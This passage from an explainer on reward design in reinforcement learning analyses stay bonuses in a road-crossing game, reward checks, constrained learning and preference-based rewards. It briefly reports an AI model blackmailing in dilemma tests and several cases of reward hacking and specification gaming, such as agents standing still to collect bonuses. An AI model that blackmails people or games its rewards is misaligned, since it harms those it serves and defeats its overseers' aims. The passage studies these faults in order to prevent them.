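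Greater variety in training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools to training conversations and varied the accompanying instructions. The model then improved faster on the dilemma tests, which did require it to use tools. They also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's intended character, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had trained on earlier.

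These results suggest that a designer who wants patience in unfamiliar situations should include explanations and varied examples as well as step penalties. But these studies did not test patience, and blackmail is much more clearly wrong than making one phone call too many. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. If a phone agent earns more by hanging up than by staying on hold, examples that explain the value of waiting do not remove that incentive.

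## How can one tell whether a shaped agent has learned patience?

The easiest measure to obtain is the return the agent earned in training, but this shaped return includes the bonus for waiting, so an agent can score well by standing still. Suppose an agent in the road-crossing game has learned to cross an empty road, and the designer then adds the stay bonus of 0.1. If the agent stops crossing, its shaped return rises from 9.41 to 10, which would look like improvement on a graph, while its task return, which excludes the bonus, falls from 9.41 to 0.

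Undiscounted reward totals, which training software often plots, can be misleading even when the bonus is small enough to be harmless. With a bonus of 0.06 and a limit of 200 steps, an agent that never leaves row 7 collects 12, while one that crosses at once collects 10. Crossing is still clearly the better policy at a discount factor of 0.99, because standing still is then worth at most 6. So the designer should score the agent on the task reward alone.

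### Three roads

To tell whether an agent is patient, the designer needs to test it on at least one road where waiting is useless, one where it helps and one where it is dangerous. On an empty road, a patient agent crosses in seven moves. If a convoy fills row 6 for the next two steps and the road is then clear, the agent waits for two steps and crosses in nine. If the agent starts in row 4, with one car about to hit it and another about to enter the square above, it steps aside. The table gives the task return of four simple policies.

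| Policy | Empty road | Convoy ahead | Car approaching in row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 9.41 | 9.23 | 9.61 |
| Always moves up | 9.41 | −10 | −10 |
| Waits two steps, then moves up | 9.23 | 9.23 | −10 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Testing only on the empty road can't distinguish a patient agent from one that ignores traffic, and testing only on the road with the convoy can't distinguish it from one that always pauses for two steps. If the score included the stay bonus of 0.1, the agent that never moves would score highest on both roads.

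A needless pause of two steps lowers the return by only 0.19, which is easy to miss among random variation, so the designer should also count the agent's moves. Varying the length of the convoy from zero to ten steps helps too, because a patient agent waits one step longer for each extra step, while an agent with a fixed pause always waits the same number of steps and walks into the longer convoys. Shuffling from side to side at the kerb earns the same task return as standing still, so a designer who wants the agent to stand still has to count sideways moves as well.

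The test also needs an agent trained without any stay bonus. If both agents wait for the convoy equally well, the bonus has contributed nothing.

A driving scene that looks easy can still expose a fault in a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method for finding scenes likely to expose such faults. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the simulated car to crash. Scenes found this way helped correct the reward more than scenes chosen for their difficulty, although the designers who made the corrections were also simulated.

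### Sweeping the stay bonus

On the empty road, the best policy changes at a stay bonus of 0.094. The designer can check whether trained agents match this calculation by training them at bonuses from 0.08 to 0.12, in steps of 0.005. An exact planner crosses the road when the bonus is 0.090 but never leaves row 7 when it is 0.095. If trained agents behave differently, the difference helps to locate the fault.

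| Result on the empty road | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses up to 0.090 and stays from 0.095 | Training finds the best policy |
| The agent stays even at 0.080 | Training is stuck, since crossing is worth 9.41 and staying only 8 |
| The agent crosses even at 0.120 | The agent has not discovered that staying is worth 12 |
| The change comes at about 0.109 | The training code treats a 200-step limit as the true end of the episode |

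The last result follows from the same arithmetic. If the limit really ends the episode, staying earns 200 bonuses instead of an endless stream, and their discounted value is 86.6 times the bonus instead of 100 times. The two policies then tie when the bonus is 9.41/86.6, or 0.109. This assumes the agent has no clock and always takes the same action in the same situation.

An agent that still crosses at 0.120 gives only limited reassurance, because longer training could teach it to stay. Near the flip, different runs may well settle on different policies, since at 0.095 staying is worth 9.50 and crossing 9.41, a difference of less than 1%. The two ends of the range are therefore more informative than the exact point of the flip.

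A further check is to start the agent in row 1, where the flip comes at a bonus of 0.1. With a bonus of 0.095, a well-trained agent should not set out from row 7 but should finish the crossing if it starts in row 1.

### What to report besides the score

An undiscounted shaped total of 10 can come from an agent that crosses at once or from one that stands still for 100 steps. Reporting each part of the reward separately makes the difference obvious, because the first agent gets its 10 from the goal and the second from stay bonuses. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) also recommends reporting the true return and the shaped return separately.

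A success rate needs a similar breakdown because crashes and timeouts both count as failures. A crash suggests that the agent is too hasty, whereas a timeout suggests that it is too still. An agent that times out may also have been moving in loops, so the designer should count how often it returns to the same situation. In the MiniGrid experiments described earlier, the agents with the fewest early deaths walked in circles and never learned to reach the goal.

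The designer should train the agent several times with different random seeds and report every run as well as the average. Even if ten runs out of ten pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. The average can also hide differences between runs, since a mean success rate of 70% might come from ten agents that each succeed 70% of the time, or from seven that always cross and three that never leave the kerb.

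### Checking the reward before training

Some faults are visible in the reward itself. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that need little or no training. Failing any of the first four shows a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The road-crossing game's reward does badly on most of the eight.

| Check | Result in the road-crossing game |
|---|---|
| Does the reward guide behaviour instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes: the stay bonus and movement penalties do, and no potential can produce them |
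| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | No: at a bonus of 0.1, never crossing an empty road ranks above crossing it |
| Does it accept a reasonable level of risk? | No: the task reward favours setting out even if almost half of all crossings end in a crash |
| Does it encourage any bad habit seen in trained agents? | Yes, if they stand at the kerb for ever |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | Yes: delays to other road users |
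| Does it count the same thing twice? | Perhaps: the crash penalty and the stay bonus both encourage waiting for cars |
| Did the designer tune it until one learner behaved well? | A risk if the designer picks the bonus by trial and error |
| Is the description of the problem complete? | Only with the discount factor, because the flip moves from 0.094 to 0.53 if γ is 0.9 |

To test a driving reward's ranking of outcomes, Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. They then ask how likely a trip must be to succeed before the reward favours setting out. The break-even probability p satisfies

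return for staying parked = p × (return for arriving) + (1 − p) × (return for crashing).

If every crash happens halfway, the distance driven per crash at this point is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

On a 10-kilometre route with p = 0.99, for example, the reward makes a crash every 995 kilometres acceptable. In the road-crossing game, without discounting or a stay bonus, the equation is 0 = 10p − 10(1 − p), so p is one half. To keep the agent at home unless at least 999 crossings in 1,000 were safe, a designer would need a crash penalty of almost 10,000. The test offers the agent only two choices, setting out now or never leaving, so an agent that can wait for a better gap is more careful than the break-even value of p implies.

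Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. At least 13 used shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The team examined ten of the papers closely, mostly with help from the original researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of those separated it from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

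Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare outcomes. Seven of those nine rewards ranked the crash above staying parked. The other two ranked staying parked higher but still allowed far too much risk. Even the most cautious reward would have allowed a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

These figures describe only the rewards, and a trained car might drive more safely than its reward required. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But these qualifications can hardly explain a 2,000-fold gap.

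One practical argument for a small crash penalty is that an agent crashes often early in training, and with a large penalty it may learn to stop driving altogether. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The true reward should reflect the risk that the designer accepts on the road, regardless of what the agent needs while learning.

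### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing a few outcomes by hand can miss faults elsewhere, so researchers have also looked for a single number that measures how much two reward functions differ. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because a potential can change every reward by a large amount without affecting the best policy, while a stay bonus of 0.1 changes only some rewards slightly and can reverse which policy is best. In their work on invariance, Skalse and colleagues group reward functions that give the same answer for a particular purpose, such as finding a best policy. A useful distance for that purpose should ignore differences within a group.

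Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). EPIC replaces each reward with a standard version,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over states S and S′ and actions A, picked at random from fixed distributions. Adding a potential-based term to R leaves C unchanged, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The distance is then

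√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two standard versions over many moves. It is 0 if they are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

Because EPIC picks the states independently, the average includes moves that can't happen, such as a jump from row 7 to row 1. The rewards for impossible moves have no effect on any policy, but they can affect the distance. STARC, a later family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, avoids this by using the environment's own rules, which the designer then has to know or estimate. One of its standard versions is

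R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s),

averaged over the possible next states. V is the value of each state under a fixed reference policy, so the formula measures how much better or worse a move is than following that policy. Adding a potential Φ to the reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s), and the potentials cancel again. The two standard rewards are then scaled to the same overall size and compared.

On the empty road, the measure detects the flip if the only actions are staying and moving up and the reference policy always moves up. Staying in row 7 has a standard reward of −0.094 under the task reward, −0.044 with a bonus of 0.05 and +0.006 with a bonus of 0.1. Over all seven rows, the distance from the task reward is about 0.01 with the smaller bonus and 0.95 with the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

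Adding a single traffic situation can hide this failure again. Suppose that in one extra state, a lorry blocks the square ahead for one step and the reference policy waits for it to pass. Moving up in that state has a standard reward of about −19, which outweighs everything else in the comparison. The distance for the bonus of 0.1 drops from 0.95 to about 0.007, even though the best policy under that bonus is still never to cross. STARC proves that a small distance limits the loss of return, but the limit includes a constant that depends on the environment, and in this example the constant has to be large. The empty-road test is therefore still needed when the distance is small.

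Training can also go very differently with two rewards at distance zero, for example when they differ only by a constant added to a potential. These distances are also of little use to a designer who has no trustworthy task reward to compare against. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead compares a person's preferences between sets of behaviours with the preferences that the reward implies. The result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't match what they want.

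### Why designers miss these faults

The arithmetic behind these checks is simple, but people trained in reinforcement learning often overlook it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 such people, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its task was to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

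Of the 30 final rewards, 25 made the right policy best when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout of a very simple game.

About 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on nearly every step. Like the stay bonus, the 0.3 looks small beside the main reward until it accumulates. All but one participant added some shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

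Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learner. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with the same algorithm at different discount factors. The rankings of the rewards at 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. With one reward, the agent was fed for about 13,000 of a possible 400,000 training steps at 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. Some of this difference may arise because the best policy also depends on the discount factor, rather than because the reward was fitted to one learner. In either case, a stay bonus that works at one discount factor may not work at another.

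The participants' own choices are weaker evidence. Of the 22 people whose rewards could be judged, 15 had abandoned a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test for overfitting, because one better result was enough and the participant might have used other settings. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the problem and a second as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn.

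People may also make these mistakes because they use rewards to communicate. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The researchers scored these responses from −1 to 1 and added up the scores for a loop that followed the path towards the house and came back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants and averaged 1.20, so a dog that maximized its total reward would have kept walking the loop instead of entering the house.

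About half the participants fell into a group that made this worse by rewarding a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Yet most participants believed that dogs care about later rewards, since 92% thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. On the last day the dog walked round the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total. Participants had reduced their rewards as the dog improved, which lowered the average total to 0.67, still above zero. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, so participants never saw a learner exploit their rewards repeatedly. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), a later paper by the same four researchers, included experiments with algorithms that did learn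 from the feedback, and again found a strong tendency to use rewards as signals.

A person told that waiting is good would understand that this doesn't apply on an empty road, but a reward-maximising agent given a stay bonus collects it on every step, even there.

### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and some of their mistakes resemble people's. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found two common faults. In the first, reward flooding, small rewards on every step add up to more than the task reward. One reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. In the second, the model misunderstood the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. Rewards too small to guide the agent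 were rarer.

The method trains an agent briefly on the first version of the reward, runs some automatic checks, and sends the results back to the language model, which revises the reward up to three times. One check flags cases where the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The table gives average success over ten runs on three MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

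| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Language model, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Language model, after revision | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

In DoorKey-8×8, the improvement over the task reward alone remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Extra training doesn't explain it, because agents with the task reward alone reached only 4.7% even when they trained for as many episodes as the whole revision process used. But shaping can also hurt. In LavaGap, both language-model rewards did worse than no shaping.

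Much of the improvement may have come from telling the model what to avoid, rather than from the diagnosis. When the model received only the training figures and a request for a better reward, success in DoorKey-8×8 was 68.6%. When it also received a standing list of common faults, but no diagnosis of its own reward, success was 87.6%.

In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave three language models a full description of the environment and the list of faults before their first attempt at each of two tasks. Revision changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction. With ten runs per comparison and large variation between runs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempt in DoorKey-8×8 already reached 99.5%, which left no room for such a benefit.

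The flag for high return and low success would identify an agent that stands at the kerb collecting stay bonuses. After 200 steps at 0.1 per step, that agent has an undiscounted return of 20 and has never reached the goal. But the flag would not identify an agent that waits 193 steps and then crosses. Only a count of steps would detect that behaviour.

The flag can also raise false alarms. In simulated running tasks that had no definition of success, the software recorded a success rate of zero however well the agent ran, so the flag went up every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. In a small rerun on KeyCorridor, success was 71% with the flag and 100% without it, although three runs per condition are too few to show that the flag did harm. It is therefore better to watch the agent after a flag than to change the reward automatically.

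Watching the agent matters even when its task score is high. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems that use language models to write rewards, examined 67 trained policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine scored above 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two people who watched the recordings judged all nine unnatural. Simple hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot scored about as well. In another task, a robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed hard enough to cause severe pain.

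The raters, both members of the research team, agreed closely on whether an agent had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had behaved naturally (0.54). Calmness may be just as hard to judge by eye. A designer who wants calmness for its own sake can make it easier to judge by deciding beforehand what to count, such as sideways moves at the kerb, steps back from the road and seconds of waiting after the last car has passed.

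## Are there better ways to ask for patience than a bonus for waiting?

A designer who knows what counts as patient behaviour still has to train the agent to behave that way. The stay bonus does this badly because it rewards waiting regardless of the traffic and for as long as the agent waits. Alternatives include rewarding only the outcome, setting a limit on crashes, fading the bonus out, and asking people which behaviour they prefer. But some goals can't be written as a step reward at all, and it helps to know whether patience is one of them.

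### What a step reward can express

Every reward in the road-crossing game is a Markov reward, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that for some tasks no Markov reward makes the acceptable policies better than all the others. Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

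A smaller case shows why this fails. Suppose the agent chooses left or right twice, and faces the second choice in the same state whatever it chose first. Left earns *a* the first time and *c* the second, while right earns *b* and then *d*. The two consistent routes earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two mixed routes earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair of routes totals *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the consistent routes can't both earn more than each of the mixed routes.

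Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires complete knowledge of the environment. A reward that works on one road may still fail on another, because even when a task has a suitable reward in each environment, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

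A rule about patience can run into the same limitation if it depends on history. Suppose the agent should wait for a gap for at most three steps and then walk to a footbridge. If lorries pass at random and all look alike, the agent is in the same state after each wait, so waiting is as good a choice on the fourth step as on the first. The value of waiting up to k steps lies between the value of going to the footbridge at once and the value of waiting indefinitely, so no Markov reward can make three steps the best limit.

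Adding a counter to the state fixes this. The counter records how many steps the agent has spent at the kerb, from 0 to 3, and the designer penalises another step there once it reads 3. The agent must be able to observe the counter, or the penalty will seem random. *Reward Machines* generalises the idea with a small program that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur and gives different rewards in each. The reward is Markov again once the state includes the program's internal state, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard learning algorithms then work. An ordinary reward machine can handle this counter, which needs only four values, but it can't count without an upper limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) offers an extension for such cases.

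A counter doesn't guarantee a sensible rule, however. If the designer uses it to give the stay bonus of 0.1 for only the first three waits, the value of never crossing an empty road falls from 10 to 0.30. But waiting three steps and then crossing is worth 9.43, against 9.41 for crossing at once, so the agent pauses for three steps at every empty road. A penalty on the fourth wait can be more harmful. If there is no footbridge and a lorry blocks the way for one more step, a penalty above about 19.3 makes stepping in front of the lorry more rewarding than waiting. And if the counter covers only stays, the agent can avoid the penalty by shuffling sideways.

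*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies tasks that no Markov reward can express, including some with several objectives and some that are sensitive to risk. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth axiom about delay.

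If patience means waiting when, and only when, it improves the outcome, rewarding it doesn't require a counter. Whether waiting helps depends on where the cars are and how they are moving, and the state can include both. A Markov reward is therefore enough, and the task reward is already Markov.

### Rewarding only the outcome

Students are usually taught to reward what the agent should achieve and let it work out how. In the road-crossing game, the designer would delete the stay bonus and the movement penalties, and set the crash penalty to reflect how bad a crash is. The delay from waiting one step at the kerb lowers the agent's return by 0.094, so the crash penalty determines how much waiting must reduce the risk of a crash to be worthwhile.

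| Crash penalty | Smallest reduction in crash risk that justifies waiting one step |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 200 |
| 100 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 106,000 |

On an empty road, waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all, so the agent crosses at once at any of these penalties.

In traffic, a crash penalty of 10,000 keeps the agent at home unless about 999 in 1,000 crossings are safe. If a crash is that bad, staying home is the right decision, and the designer should look for another route rather than lower the penalty.

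Learning is a bigger problem, because the reward is sparse and an untrained agent that crashes often may receive a huge penalty many times before it first reaches the goal. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) tested a large penalty for failing on agents that had to collect data and finish at set locations. Over 30 training runs, agents with the large penalty took about 106 steps on average. Agents with no penalty took 28, and agents whose penalty the algorithm adjusted during training took 18. A different fixed penalty might have done better, but the result shows that a large penalty for failure can prevent an agent from learning to succeed. Potential-based shaping can help with learning, though it doesn't prevent accidents during training.

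Outcome rewards also ignore manner, so a designer who prefers standing still to shuffling has to add something.

### Setting a limit on crashes

Few designers can say how many successful crossings are worth one crash. It may be easier to say what crash rate they would accept, such as 1%. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets this rate as a limit, and the agent maximises its return among the policies that stay within it.

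Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of this at the games company Ubisoft. They first measured how hard it is to choose penalties by hand. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. Many of the weights worked when the marker was the only requirement. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that met both and did well at the task, and with all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

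Their alternative adjusts the weight, λ, during training. For each requirement, the designer writes a test that gives 1 when the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is then a rate that the designer can compare with a limit. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on its reward minus λ times the result of the test.
2. Measure how often the unwanted behaviour occurred in recent experience.
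3. Change λ to max(0, λ + η × (measured rate − limit)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

In the road-crossing game, λ would be the crash penalty. The table shows three updates with a limit of 1%, η = 100 and invented crash rates.

| λ during training | Crash rate | Adjustment | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | +5 | 15 |
| 15 | 3% | +2 | 17 |
| 17 | 0.5% | −0.5 | 16.5 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is safer than it needs to be.

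Roy and colleagues applied five requirements one at a time, and the agent learned to meet each of them and reach the goal. When they applied all five together, it met the limits but failed at the task entirely. It had learned a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a limit, much like an agent that stays at the kerb because it never crashes there. Adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes fixed the problem. The agent learned faster when the weight on that requirement also multiplied the main reward, which included some guidance towards the goal. The method then worked on a much larger map with four limits, although the required success rate there was only 80%.

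The comparison with hand-picked weights is less one-sided than the counts suggest, because agents in the grid search trained for 3 million steps, while those with five requirements trained for 10 million and were helped by the success requirement. Even so, searching 343 combinations takes a lot of compute, whether or not a good one exists.

### What can go wrong with a limit

A limit on crashes has to apply to episodes. Roy and colleagues average over steps, which suits behaviour such as standing in lava, but a crash happens at most once per episode. An agent that always waits for 99 steps and walks into a car on the hundredth meets a limit of 1% per step while crashing in every episode.

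A limit on the average crash rate may still permit more risk than the designer intended. Suppose the only available crossing has a 2% chance of a crash. With a limit of 1%, the best policy attempts the crossing in a random half of episodes and takes the full 2% risk each time. Roy and colleagues note that in constrained problems, unlike ordinary ones, the best policy may have to be random. Also, if the agent is crashing in only 0.2% of episodes, λ falls, and the agent can take more risks to save time, up to the limit. Keeping the ordinary crash penalty and adding λ to it would give the agent a reason to be safer than the limit requires.

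In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur describes training video-game cars at Ubisoft to stay near a path and close to a target speed. The cars met every requirement by turning round and driving the wrong way at the right speed until the episode ended. Adding a requirement to make progress along the path fixed this. Brodeur also warns against impossible requirements, because their weights keep growing. Roy and colleagues showed this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The weight rose until training collapsed, and the agent did not recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. Making all the weights add up to 1 prevented the collapse.

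Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement, because its weight sets a trade-off rather than a level. In one example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. If the designer instead adds c × sin x to the quantity being minimised, no value of c gives 30°. The best x is 90° for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0° for any c above 1, which is needlessly strict.

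The stay bonus is also all-or-nothing. Suppose a designer asks for an average wait of three steps on the empty road and lets the algorithm adjust the bonus. The agent crosses at once when the bonus is below 0.094, so the algorithm raises it, and never leaves when the bonus is above 0.094, so the algorithm lowers it. Training can swing around 0.094 unless the agent learns to stay with probability three in four on each step, which gives an average wait of three. Ramirez and colleagues found that in their example, too, an adjustable weight reached the right answer only with enough damping in the updates. They accept that fixed penalties may suit soft preferences. A mild preference for standing still over shuffling is a soft preference, but a maximum crash rate is not.

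### Recent tests of limits and blocked actions

The largest recent test suggests treating a limit as a target that training may miss. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. It compares the update described above with a version meant to reduce swings by also reacting directly to the size of the current violation. Both methods were tested with two limits per task, for 16 cases in all.

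Averaged over ten runs, the simple update exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 cases, by at most 11%. The more elaborate one exceeded it in 7, and in one navigation task it reached 27 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of that update, so a better-tuned version might do well. Neither update was best in every case, even within a single task. Individual runs also varied so much that some could exceed the limit even when the average didn't. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one needed. A designer who wants at most 1% of crossings to end in a crash might therefore train for 0.5% and then test each agent separately.

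Ending an episode when the agent breaks a limit can weaken other penalties. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) considers a method in which a violation raises the chance of termination and scales down the reward to match, including any penalties. If a movement carries a penalty of 2 and the violation raises the chance of termination to 90%, the effective penalty is only 0.2, so the agent can reduce the penalty for that movement by breaking the limit. The proposed remedy is to use no negative rewards, but rewards that are never negative can give an agent a reason to prolong the episode, as they did in imitation learning.

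A designer can also block an action outright. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) studies tutoring programs that earn reward for keeping pupils engaged, whether or not the pupils learn. Its method blocks an exercise until the pupil has mastered what it builds on, and also limits problems such as a lack of progress. Of the methods tested, only this one reduced reward hacking in every condition, and reward shaping did no better than having no safeguard. Pupils' gains in mastery, as estimated by a model, were 18% and 54% higher on data from two teaching platforms.

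In the road-crossing game, the designer could block the move up whenever a car is about to enter the square ahead. The agent would then wait for cars from the start of training, regardless of any bonus. This works only if the traffic forecast is correct and at least one safe action remains available, so a designer who blocks moves into traffic should not also block the sideways step that saves an agent in row 4.

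Removing a bad behaviour doesn't necessarily teach the good one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot with a sensor that could not distinguish clean floor from dirt under a rug. When its reward came only from the sensor, the robot covered two of the four pieces of dirt and delivered none to the bin. With a fixed penalty for covering dirt or leaving it undelivered, it covered none, but it delivered only two pieces and was still carrying a third at the end. The penalty was also not enough by itself. In an earlier version, training gradually overwrote the stored demonstrations of honest cleaning, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the robot trained without the penalty. Osei tested only one layout, so the result may not hold in other rooms.

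### Fading the bonus out

Another option is to phase out the shaping during training. The agent trains on R + wF, where R is the task reward, F is the shaping term and the weight w falls from 1 to 0. Once w reaches 0, only R is left, so with enough further training the agent should settle on a policy that is good for the task.

Fading out a shaping reward works best when the reward leads the agent towards the goal, as it did for the four-legged robots of Rudin and colleagues, but a stay bonus leads it away. If the bonus in the road-crossing game falls steadily from 0.1 to zero, crossing an empty road becomes the best policy after only 6% of the schedule, but by then the agent may have learned to stand still. If it stands still except for a random action on one step in ten, it makes about four moves up and four down in 200 steps, so it will seldom reach the goal and find out that crossing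 now earns more reward.

How quickly w fades also matters, as it did when Behboudian and colleagues phased out advice. If w falls too quickly, the agent may learn little from the shaping. If training stops soon after w reaches zero, the agent may keep habits that only the shaping rewarded.

Fading out the bonus can't preserve a preference that lowers task reward, since further training pushes the agent to drop it. Habits that don't lower task reward may survive. If an agent has learned to stand still while lorries pass, for example, the task reward favours neither standing still nor shuffling once the bonus is gone.

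### Learning from people's comparisons

People often find it easier to recognise a patient crossing than to define one. A designer can show someone two recorded episodes, ask which is better, and train a network to predict the answers. The network assigns a reward to each step, and a common method assumes that the probability of a person preferring episode A to episode B is

1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A)),

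where G_A and G_B are the total learned rewards. Training adjusts the step rewards until these probabilities fit the answers, and the agent then learns from them.

The choice of recordings matters because several rewards may fit the same answers. If people see only busy roads, they will prefer agents that wait to agents that crash. A reward for avoiding crashes and a reward for standing still both fit that preference, so the network may learn the equivalent of the stay bonus. To prevent this, the comparisons need to include an empty road where one agent crosses at once and another pauses for no reason.

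The limits on step rewards also apply here, since the theorem of Abel and colleagues covers rankings of whole episodes. Suppose a person watching an agent at an empty road prefers a two-step pause to either no pause or a four-step pause. Without discounting, if each stay has a learned reward of s, the first preference requires 2s > 0 and the second requires 2s > 4s. No value of s satisfies both. The network needs a counter or some other memory of the episode to represent these preferences.

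Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* applied comparisons to the style of video-game characters. One agent was rewarded for reaching a goal quickly, and it scraped along two walls on the way. The designer wanted a more central path, like a human player's. A hand-written penalty for being near a wall could push the path too far from the walls. When the reward for style was too large, the agent ignored the goal and went to the point farthest from the walls.

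The team instead started with an agent that could already reach the goal, showed a designer pairs of short clips of its movement, and trained a reward network on the designer's choices. About 50 comparisons were enough for this simple task. The researchers acted as the designer and had not yet run a user study. They also measured style by the average distance from the nearest wall, although they had argued that the style they wanted involved more than avoiding walls. Short clips are less suitable for judging patience, because a clip of an agent standing at a kerb may leave out the lorry it is waiting for.

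A learned style reward still has to be combined with the task reward. The team's first attempt gave style too much weight, and the agent failed at the task. They then subtracted the previous step's style reward from the current one, which they called potential-based shaping. As they describe it, they left out the discount factor, as Jeon and colleagues did with their running robot. The small part of the style reward that remains after the subtraction may explain some of the change in behaviour.

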